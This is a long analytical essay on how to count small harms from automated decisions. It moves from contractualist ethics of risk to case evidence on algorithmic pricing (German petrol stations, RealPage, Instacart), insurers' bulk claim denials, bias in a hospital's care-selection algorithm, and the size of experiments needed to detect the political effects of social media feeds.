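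The views give different answers when the costs fall unevenly. Suppose the board saves 39 million customers 15 dollars each, but its rules make deliveries more expensive in remote areas, leaving another million customers 18 dollars worse off. If people may object only on their own behalf, and only the size of each complaint matters, the 18-dollar complaint is the strongest and the board should be abolished. Full aggregation favours keeping the board because the savings total 585 million dollars and the losses 18 million. Limited aggregation also favours keeping it, because 15 dollars is close enough to 18 for the smaller claims to count. It is hard to believe that a difference of three dollars should decide the matter for 40 million people, so at least in this case, adding seems better than comparing one person with another.

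The case would be different if the company paid for the board by ending deliveries to housebound people who have no other way to get food. Scanlon and Voorhoeve would both protect them, however much the other customers saved. Norcross would have to weigh their loss against those savings. The company could probably keep those deliveries and charge everyone else a few cents more, which all three philosophers would prefer.

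### Risk and the benefit screen

The benefit screen raises a separate problem, because the average claimant runs a risk of only 0.5%, yet about 10,000 people suffer a grave loss. Parfit warned against ignoring small risks that someone takes many times. If many reactors each had many parts with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on a given day, and engineers ignored those chances, a disaster would follow fairly soon. An agency can't dismiss a 0.5% risk as negligible either. Contractualists, the philosophers who follow Scanlon, disagree about what it should consider instead.

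Suppose the screen saves enough staff time to pay each claimant 30 dollars more a year, and wrongly ending a claimant's payments costs her 5,000 dollars. Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. A 0.5% risk of losing 5,000 dollars is an expected loss of 25 dollars, so the average claimant comes out 5 dollars ahead and has no complaint. Ex post contractualists judge a policy by how things will turn out and, as Zameska describes them, consider the full value of an outcome, however improbable it is. On this view, the agency should not use the screen, because some claimant will lose 5,000 dollars and perhaps her flat, and nobody who would go without the extra 30 dollars has an objection nearly as strong.

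Johann Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise fails. About 1,000 children will die if the authorities choose the second vaccine, but a parent who thought only of her own child could sensibly prefer it. The authorities can therefore justify it to every child. An ex post contractualist seems to have to choose the first vaccine, and perhaps also to oppose air travel and large construction projects, since these are almost certain to kill someone.

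Frick's approach also lets the number of people harmed matter without adding up different people's losses. If the screen made 20,000 errors, the average claimant would face a 1% risk and an expected loss of 50 dollars, so her own complaint would be twice as strong.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* replies that the approach has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging risky policies ex post. One difficulty is that the approach can give weight to ignorance. If the agency discovers which 10,000 people its screen will wrong, their complaints rise from 25 dollars to 5,000, although they would suffer the same losses either way. An agency that wanted to keep its screen would then have a reason not to find out who they are. Norcross gives an example in which such ignorance seems irrelevant. Accidents have killed almost everyone in New York, and a governor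 wants the few survivors dead. Dropping a hydrogen bomb, so that nobody ever learns who they were, would be no better than having soldiers record their names and shoot them.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a compromise that would reduce a person's complaint in line with the objective risk she faces, not because of the decision-maker's ignorance. This makes a large difference for software. If the screen follows a fixed rule and a claimant's records are already in the agency's files, she will get the same score every time. She is therefore certain either to keep her benefit or to lose it, rather than having a 0.5% chance of losing it. The agency could answer that next year's records did not exist when it adopted the policy, so some real chance remained. But that answer no longer applies once the records arrive, and the agency could still test the screen before stopping anyone's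 payments.

The average also hides the claimants who face the highest risk. In the earlier example, claimants with casual jobs had a 2.5% chance of a wrongful ending, for an expected loss of 125 dollars. Everyone else had about a 0.28% chance, for an expected loss of 14 dollars. An extra 30 dollars more than covers the expected loss for most claimants, but it leaves the 200,000 people with casual jobs 95 dollars worse off on average. Once the agency gives separate figures for the two groups, the screen therefore fails Frick's test as well. Dollars may also understate the harm. If losing 5,000 dollars and then a home is three times as bad as losing the money alone, even claimants without casual jobs have an expected loss worth about 42 dollars, which is more than the extra 30 dollars covers.

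Another objection, from *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. On their view, a claimant whose prospects were good when the agency adopted the policy has no complaint if she turns out to be unlucky. But hardly anyone would accept an agency keeping the money after it discovered its mistake.

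John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante approach handles many public health cases well, especially where helping the greatest number conflicts with helping those most at risk. The approach may not fit all our intuitions or provide a complete ethics of risk, but any such ethics should take account of what it gets right. This seems a sensible way to judge the benefit screen. The agency should be able to show that each group of claimants has a good prospect, which requires error rates for the whole system. It should also find and repay the people it wrongs, and it needs individual files to do that.

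### Why the election is different

The change to the social media feed causes very little individual harm to add up. The 20,000 voters suffer no private losses, and they don't each face a small risk of a grave one, so any harm is what Smuha calls societal.

Parfit applies arithmetic to elections, citing one estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding who becomes president. There were about 200 million Americans when he wrote, so he concludes that a vote for the better candidate does more good than harm if the average American would gain from her victory more than half of what the voter gives up by voting. The same calculation applies to a company that can shift 40,000 votes, which has a far greater chance of deciding the result.

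However, the calculation can't start until somebody says which candidate is better. If the feed helped the better one, the total would be a benefit, and under full aggregation that would count in the company's favour. People who think a company shouldn't choose their government would object whoever won, so their complaint can't be that the losses add up to too much.

Scanlon's theory has a different difficulty. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that the theory considers only reasons that bear on individuals, and excludes direct appeals to impersonal values such as natural beauty or cultural goods. The fairness of an election could look like one of those impersonal values. A contractualist can reply that every citizen has a personal reason to object when a company secretly gains power over who governs her. This seems right, but each citizen's reason would be just as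 strong in a country half the size, and it applies before anyone knows whether the race will be close. A consequence threshold for such cases would have to be based on the company's power over the result, and the number of votes it moved in one election is only a rough guide to that power.

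## Evidence on prices and eligibility

The grocery service's manager can easily work out what the surcharge costs customers, because it adds exactly 30 cents to every order. Real pricing software raises some prices and lowers others, and nobody can observe what the same customers would have paid without it. Researchers have to estimate those payments, and the total can change a great deal depending on the estimate. Totals of wrongly denied benefits are also uncertain, because somebody has to find out which denials were wrong.

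### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software may help a company earn more simply by predicting demand better. Economists worry more that it weakens competition, even if no managers agree to fix prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market where learning programs set prices against each other.

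Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry for every price it could charge after every combination of the sellers' last prices. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. In each round a program charged a price, received a profit and updated the matching entry. It chose at random at first, and then more and more often chose the price with the highest estimate. The study measured the result as

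profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means the sellers compete fully, and a gain of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist. The programs' gains ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. Although they had no instructions to collude and could not communicate, they learned to answer a price cut by temporarily lowering prices and then gradually raising them again. At typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than a year and a half at one price change a minute, though prices began to rise much earlier.

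Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in real prices. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had prices for the whole country from 2016 to 2018. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list four signs in a summary of the study: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to changes in the oil price, and how it reacted to changes in the weather. If at least two of these shifted most sharply within the same four weeks, the researchers counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

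Well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and more profitable even without it. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often help to pay for new technology. They found that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%. The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. If better prediction were the main cause, a station without competitors should have gained too, so this pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition.

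An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), estimated the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, which adds 1.60 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, an amount few drivers would contest. The draft also shows how uncertain the measurement is. It used three signs of adoption, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase in margins of only 9%. Neither version can show whether competing stations bought the same software, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company behaved anticompetitively.

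### Rent-setting software

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, gives the best-known national estimate: RealPage's software cost tenants 3.8 billion dollars in 2023. It estimates that tenants in buildings that used the software overpaid by an average of 70 dollars a month, or 4% of their rent. At 840 dollars per home per year, the total corresponds to about 4.5 million homes.

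The council used a model, set out in the *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), instead of comparing rents before and after landlords adopted the software. The model depends on how many tenants leave when rents rise. If one building raises its rent, tenants can move next door, but they have fewer places to go if all the buildings using the same software raise rents together. Suppose a flat costs a landlord 900 dollars a month, and a 1% rent increase would drive away 10% of the tenants. The most profitable rent is then 1,000 dollars by the standard formula. If landlords act together and a 1% increase drives away only 7.5%, the most profitable rent is about 1,038 dollars. The council calculated this kind of difference for each metropolitan area and multiplied it by the number of homes.

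The model assumes that landlords who use the same software coordinate their rents, as the lawsuits against RealPage alleged. The council cites research at the Wharton School that supports this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate does not measure what tenants lost. The council had data only for whole metropolitan areas, and it describes the result as an indication of size, not a precise value. It thinks the true cost is probably higher, because landlords without the software can raise their rents when their competitors do. RealPage told Axios (2025) that the report was "riddled with flawed assumptions".

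The council left out any benefits of the software, so the 3.8 billion dollars also doesn't measure its overall effect on rents. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, mentions evidence that such software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. RealPage's own staff have sometimes claimed a large effect. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes an executive who was asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville and replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." A sales boast is weak evidence of how much the software raised rents, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that the software didn't raise them at all.

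The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the company's software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and would allow the software to be trained on such data only if it is at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay the government nothing. In the tenants' own lawsuits, more than two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million, less than 4% of the council's estimate for a single year. Because the parties settled, no court had to decide whether that estimate was right.

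### From one basket to a yearly total

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, lets shoppers buy from many chains through one app. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to test whether Instacart shoppers saw the same prices. In each of five tests in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their baskets at the same time and took screenshots. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent in usable data.

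About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals differed by about 7%. The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart. This fits the company's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, though a sample of this size could miss a small link. The volunteers were not representative of Americans, and nobody completed a purchase.

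Instacart replied that most customers see the standard price, that only ten retailers ran such tests, and that the tests were short. It told CBS (2025) that the tests were "not dynamic pricing" because prices never changed in real time. Target, whose prices varied in the study, said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and been testing how large that charge should be. Instacart ended the whole programme on 22 December, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

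Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. But a household would lose that much only if it always paid the highest price instead of the lowest, and shoppers whom the software assigns at random will sometimes get low prices.

The results from a Target in North Canton, Ohio, allow a better estimate. The cheapest basket cost 84.43 dollars. About 63% of shoppers were offered that price or 84.81, 21% were offered 87.91 and 13% were offered 90.47. On average, shoppers would have paid about 1.65 dollars more than the lowest total, or roughly 2%. Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, so if the average order cost 100 dollars, a difference of 2% would come to 600 million dollars a year. That total rests on four assumptions:

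1. Every order was part of a test. If only a tenth were, the total falls to 60 million.
2. The average order cost 100 dollars, a round number chosen for this example.
3. Prices everywhere varied as much as they did in North Canton on one day.
4. Without the tests, everyone would have paid the lowest price.

The last assumption matters most. If Instacart would otherwise have charged everyone the average price, the tests cost shoppers nothing as a group, because the extra that some paid equaled what others saved. If the standard price would have been higher than the average, the tests saved shoppers money overall. The screenshots aren't enough to determine which baseline is right, but Instacart's records probably are, since they should show the prices it charged before and after each test. A regulator who wanted to calculate the total would therefore need access to the company's data and would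 have to specify the baseline in advance.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says it found such a total in a company's own documents. In a 2023 lawsuit filed with a group of states, it alleges that Amazon used a secret program called Project Nessie to find products whose prices other online shops would raise if Amazon did. Amazon allegedly raised those prices, waited for the other shops to follow, and then kept them high. The FTC alleges that this earned Amazon more than a billion dollars in extra profit, and that in April 2018 alone Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items customers bought.

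Amazon disputes these allegations. It says it designed Nessie to stop its automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, ran it on a limited set of products, and abandoned it years ago because it did not work as intended. The judge set a trial for February 2027. If the FTC proves its figure, the case will show that a company can estimate the total effect of its pricing policy while no customer knows the policy exists. But a figure for Amazon's profits would still leave out what shoppers paid at other shops that followed Amazon's prices.

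Another study, Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), found lower prices on Amazon, where sellers use software to bid for prominent places in search results as well as to set prices. If the programs learn to bid less against each other, the sellers spend less on advertising and can charge less. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study used nearly 2,400 product searches, repeated over time, and the lower prices appeared in categories where pricing software was common and shoppers considered few options. Some other difference between the categories could explain part of this pattern, but the finding is still a good reason not to assume that sellers overcharge in every market full of pricing software.

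### New pricing laws

Several American states have responded with laws on how companies set prices, but none of those described here depends on a total. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (2025) requires most companies that personalise prices with customers' data to display a notice that an algorithm set the price. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't tell shoppers which data the company used or whether the price went up or down. The law also wouldn't cover Instacart's tests if, as the company says, they used no personal data.

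Another New York law from 2025 bars landlords from using software to coordinate rents. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement and from coercing others into following its recommendations. Both laws address cases like RealPage's, in which separate companies use the same program. Legislators in Colorado, Georgia and Illinois considered outright bans on prices based on personal data, but the Colorado bill's sponsors dropped it in 2025 after strong opposition from industry.

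### When a higher price is a loss

When a price rises, most of what customers lose is a transfer to the seller, so even a correct total of their losses can overstate the loss to society. Society as a whole loses only when people stop buying something that was worth more to them than it cost to provide. Suppose the 30-cent surcharge leads customers to give up 20 million further orders, each of which would have earned the company 2 dollars in profit. The company loses 40 million dollars, and customers lose up to 30 cents of benefit per order, or about 3 million dollars in total if the average is 15 cents. The net loss is then 43 million dollars, compared with a transfer of 600 million.

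The same applies to the rent estimate. Most of the 3.8 billion dollars that tenants may have lost would have gone to landlords, and the net loss would have come from homes that stood empty because the rent was too high. A regulator who cares only about waste would count a small part of the total. But a transfer from poor tenants to rich property companies can be unjust or illegal even if it wastes nothing. A threshold should specify whether it counts consumers' losses or only the net loss, because in the grocery example one is about fourteen times the other.

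Personalised prices complicate this because they can raise some people's prices and lower others'. Suppose a product costs 4 dollars to make and three shoppers value it at 18, 12 and 6 dollars. A seller who must choose one price earns most by charging 12 dollars, and the third shopper goes without. A seller who can charge each shopper just under what they would pay will sell to all three. Society gains 2 dollars, because the third shopper values the product at 2 dollars more than it costs to make. However, the first shopper now pays almost 6 dollars more, and nearly all the benefit goes to the seller.

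*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) argues that the danger is greatest when shoppers are badly informed or make predictable mistakes. If the first shopper thinks a vitamin pill is worth 18 dollars but its benefit to him is worth only 8, he loses 4 dollars at the uniform price and about 10 at the personalised one. A company that uses software to estimate what people will pay can profit from his mistake without anyone there knowing he has made one. The paper recommends well-designed disclosure to correct such mistakes. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), replying to critics in *Algorithmic Harm*, also discuss the costs of forbidding personalisation, which can benefit consumers in many ways. A ban would protect the first shopper from the higher price but leave the third without the product.

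For these reasons, it is hard to infer harm from the amount of money alone. Two companies could each shift 600 million dollars a year through their pricing, one by giving discounts to poor customers and charging richer ones more, and the other by finding the people who least understand what they are buying and charging them more. An investigator would need to know who paid more and why.

### Who gets extra care

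Denied access is harder to express in money, and one well-known study measured it in illness instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that a large American hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the hospital had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

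The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In a simulation that selected patients by illness rather than cost, the Black share of patients above that threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study did not measure how many people became sicker because they missed the programme. It also examined only one hospital, although the industry estimated that similar tools covered some 200 million Americans a year.

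As with the benefit claimants in casual jobs, only a comparison between groups could reveal the bias. The researchers could make that comparison because they had medical records for almost 50,000 people. They then worked with the software's maker on a version that predicted a combination of illness and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used software to compare each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which the insurer considered a test or treatment justified. If a claim didn't match, the software put it in a batch for a company doctor to reject. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

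Most of the sums were modest. When Cigna considered adding one kind of nerve test to the list, it expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. As with the grocery surcharge, the company could estimate the total beforehand.

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple matching and no AI, sped up payment to doctors, and reviewed claims only after treatment, so it denied nobody care. The last point is fair, but patients may then have to pay for treatment they have already received. ProPublica's evidence shows that Cigna's doctors could not have read the files, although the law and Cigna's own policies appeared to require a proper medical review. It doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, because a quick rejection can still be correct.

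### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

The largest figures on denied care concern Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of the older and disabled Americans in the federal Medicare programme. Patients often need a plan's approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF reported in January 2026 that the plans had decided nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and denied about 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures do not separate decisions that software made or influenced from the rest.

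Appeal results don't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong, because the people who appeal may differ from those who don't. In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the families of two patients who had died allege that the company relied on a program called nH Predict to cut short the patients' nursing care. They allege that the program has an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appeal win more than nine times out of ten, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to decide coverage. Even if both percentages are right, they don't show that 90% of the denials were wrong, for the same reason.

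Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests. The first wrongly denied 100 of them. Its patients usually know when they have a strong case, so 48 of the 100 wronged patients appeal and win, while only 12 of the other 900 appeal, and they lose. The second wrongly denied 800, but its patients can't tell whether they have a strong case. Six per cent of the wronged patients and 6% of the others appeal, which again gives 48 wins and 12 losses. Both insurers reverse 80% of their 60 appeals, although the first was wrong in 10% of its denials and the second in 80%.

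The Medicare Advantage figures allow almost as wide a range. About 380,000 denials ended in a successful appeal, and about 3.6 million were never appealed. The error rate was about 9% if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, and about 98% if all of them were. Strong cases may be more common among appeals because people with good evidence are more willing to try. But some of the patients whom a wrong denial hurts most may be too ill to appeal, or may die first. A reversal also does not always mean the plan made a mistake, since a doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

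A random sample of all denials avoids this problem. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of 250 requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. Its medical and coverage experts found that 13% met Medicare's rules, so the plans should have approved them. Because the sample was small, the true rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. If the same rate applied in 2024, between about 370,000 and 700,000 of that year's 4.1 million denials would have been wrong. The rate may have changed since 2019, especially as insurers automated more of their reviews. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of this work. That does not prove that automation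 caused the rise or that the extra denials were wrong. A new random sample of 250 denials from a recent week would give a better estimate of the current error rate than appeals would, however many there were.

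## Evidence on ranking, moderation and chatbot replies

The inspector general needed only 250 files to estimate the error rate of Medicare Advantage denials, because wrong denials were fairly common and a doctor could recognise one. A change to a social media feed, however, may shift each user's opinions so slightly that nobody could identify anyone it affected. Researchers can detect such a shift only by comparing groups, and smaller shifts require larger groups.

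### How large an experiment has to be

Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If people's ratings of a political party have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a d of 0.02 is a difference of half a point.

With n people in each group, chance alone typically makes the two averages differ by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, known as 80% power, a true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

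d = 2.8 × √(2/n), or n ≈ 16 ÷ d².

An effect of 0.2 therefore needs about 400 people in each group, and an effect of 0.02 needs about 40,000.

An experiment on the invented election would need far more people. The new feed makes 0.2% of voters switch candidates, which raises one candidate's share of the vote by 0.2 percentage points. In a close race, individual votes have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the effect size d is 0.004 and each group needs a million people. The two groups together would include a fifth of the country's 10 million voters. If researchers know how people voted last time, and this explains 80% of the variation in how they vote now, 200,000 per group would be enough. An outside team without that information that recruits 2,500 people per group can reliably detect only a shift of 4 points or more.

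An effect this small can still decide an election, since it moves the margin by 40,000 votes. But it could fade before polling day, or a rival company's feed could push about as many voters the other way. The losing candidate's campaign might also notice her falling support and buy more advertising. An experiment measures the effect on its participants at one moment, and someone who multiplies the result by the whole population assumes that none of this happens.

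### Facebook's early experiments

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

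The researchers estimated that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 because a close friend had received it. Together that was 0.14% of the voting-age population. They note that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The researchers assumed that the message had no effect on users whose voting records they could not match, so the estimate is cautious in that respect. If the message worked equally well on all 60 million users, the direct effect would be about 234,000 votes.

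The estimate is also less precise than one might expect from an experiment on 61 million people. Only 1% of users received no message, and if the researchers matched a tenth of them, as they did overall, the comparison group had about 63,000 people. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.48 points or more. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points, which means the number of direct votes, estimated at 60,000, could be anywhere from 9,000 to 110,000.

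Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and reported the results in *Social influence and political mobilization*. Turnout was 74.08% among users whom Facebook assigned to receive its messages and 73.91% among those it did not, a gap that chance could explain. After the researchers adjusted for who had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points and became barely statistically significant. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them from friends of the recipients. Two experiments with similar results are good evidence that a platform can raise turnout. Neither shows that Facebook helped a particular candidate, since it encouraged everyone to vote. A company that sent such a message only to one party's supporters could help that party without changing anyone's opinion.

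Facebook's next well-known experiment caused a scandal. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some emotional posts from the feeds of hundreds of thousands of users to see whether their own posts would change. The results appeared in the journal PNAS in 2014. Verma (2014), *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editorial response, states that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rules that bind publicly funded researchers.

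The experiment included 689,003 people, with about 155,000 in each group. When Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand (an effect size of 0.02). The share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The paper reports an effect size of 0.001 for this increase, but its test statistic implies about 0.01, so the reported figure is probably an error. To detect an effect size of 0.001, the researchers would have needed 16 million people in each group.

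*Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the researchers' argument that even an effect size of 0.001 would have meant "hundreds of thousands of emotion expressions in status updates per day" in early 2013. This figure counts words and posts, so it doesn't show that hundreds of thousands of people felt worse. For example, a user whose friends seem gloomy might tactfully keep a cheerful holiday photo to herself without feeling worse.

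### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in 2023. The change altered how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. The experiment had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. But even with 10,000 people in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect, by the simple formula, is 0.04, ten times the effect in the invented election.

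In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned the comparison in *Science*, pointing out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around election day, while the experiment was running. The ranked feed therefore probably showed less misinformation than usual. Because Meta assigned users at random, the experiment is still a fair test of the feed it ran that autumn. But it doesn't measure the effects of the ordinary feed, and a company that can change its feed during a study can make the feed look harmless, even unintentionally.

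Two later studies, both on X (formerly Twitter), did not depend on the company in this way, though it could still change its algorithm without telling anyone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked American users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

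The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one part, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants. In the other part, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts at random points in some participants' feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties.

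That comparison makes the results sound more certain than they are. The plausible range for the warmer feelings is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be close to zero. The study could reliably detect only a shift of at least about 2.8 degrees in that group, and statistically significant effects in such small experiments tend to be overestimates. The results are more credible because the two parts of the study found effects in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility. Whether the effect would last is unknown. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension demoted hostile posts, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

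Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023 by paying 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one shifted to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and current news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.21. The researchers found no effect on which party people supported or on how they felt about the other party.

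Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches the result from Facebook and Instagram. The accounts people followed may explain why. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations, and users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Users who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed, so they still saw those accounts' posts. If this explanation is right, an official who tested a feed by turning it off for some users would wrongly conclude that it had never influenced them.

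The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from those who had accepted the default. The results also come from one platform in one year, and the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. On a platform that promoted activists from both sides, some users might move left and others right. These shifts would cancel out in the average, even though the country had become more divided.

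None of these studies of ranked feeds measured effects on election results. They make it likely that ranking can change some political opinions, and by much more than the invented company would need if changes in opinion turned directly into votes. But many people who come to care more about immigration will still vote as they did before.

### When everyone's feed changes

Experiments on individual users have another limitation, which larger samples do not remove. They measure only the difference between two groups, so they miss any effect that both groups share. In Bond and colleagues' experiment on election day in 2010, almost all the friends of users who saw no message did see one, and some of those users may have voted because of their friends. The researchers therefore had to estimate the influence of friends separately, and they estimated that it accounted for more than four fifths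 of the extra votes.

Writers also respond to how a platform ranks their posts. Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts for only a few hundred people, so a politician with 100,000 readers would not have noticed. If X did the same for everyone, she might lose much of her audience. She might then write more politely, and the change could achieve more than the experiment suggested. Or she might learn to phrase her attacks so that the language model missed them, which would shrink the improvement. News organisations and campaigns would adapt too, and an experiment on a few hundred readers cannot predict the result.

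A platform could try to capture these reactions by changing the feed for entire regions, but the experiment would then have only as many units to compare as there are regions. Suppose the invented company divides its country into 20 regions and gives the new feed to ten of them. If the change in a candidate's vote share since the last election has a standard deviation of 2 points between regions, because of local scandals and factory closures, the experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 2.5 points or more. This is more than 12 times the 0.2-point shift that decides the invented election. With millions of users, the company could measure a small effect on individuals, but it could measure the combined effect on whole regions only very roughly and would struggle to detect a small one.

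### Mistaken removals

Errors in content moderation are easier to count, because a reviewer can compare a removed post with the rule it supposedly broke. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a group that accuses platforms of censorship, quotes Meta's admission that it removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. At that rate, every million removals would include 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

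Meta later published more precise figures for the third quarter of 2025. More than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Over the quarter's 92 days, that averages about 397,000 a day on Facebook and 176,000 on Instagram, or 573,000 in total.

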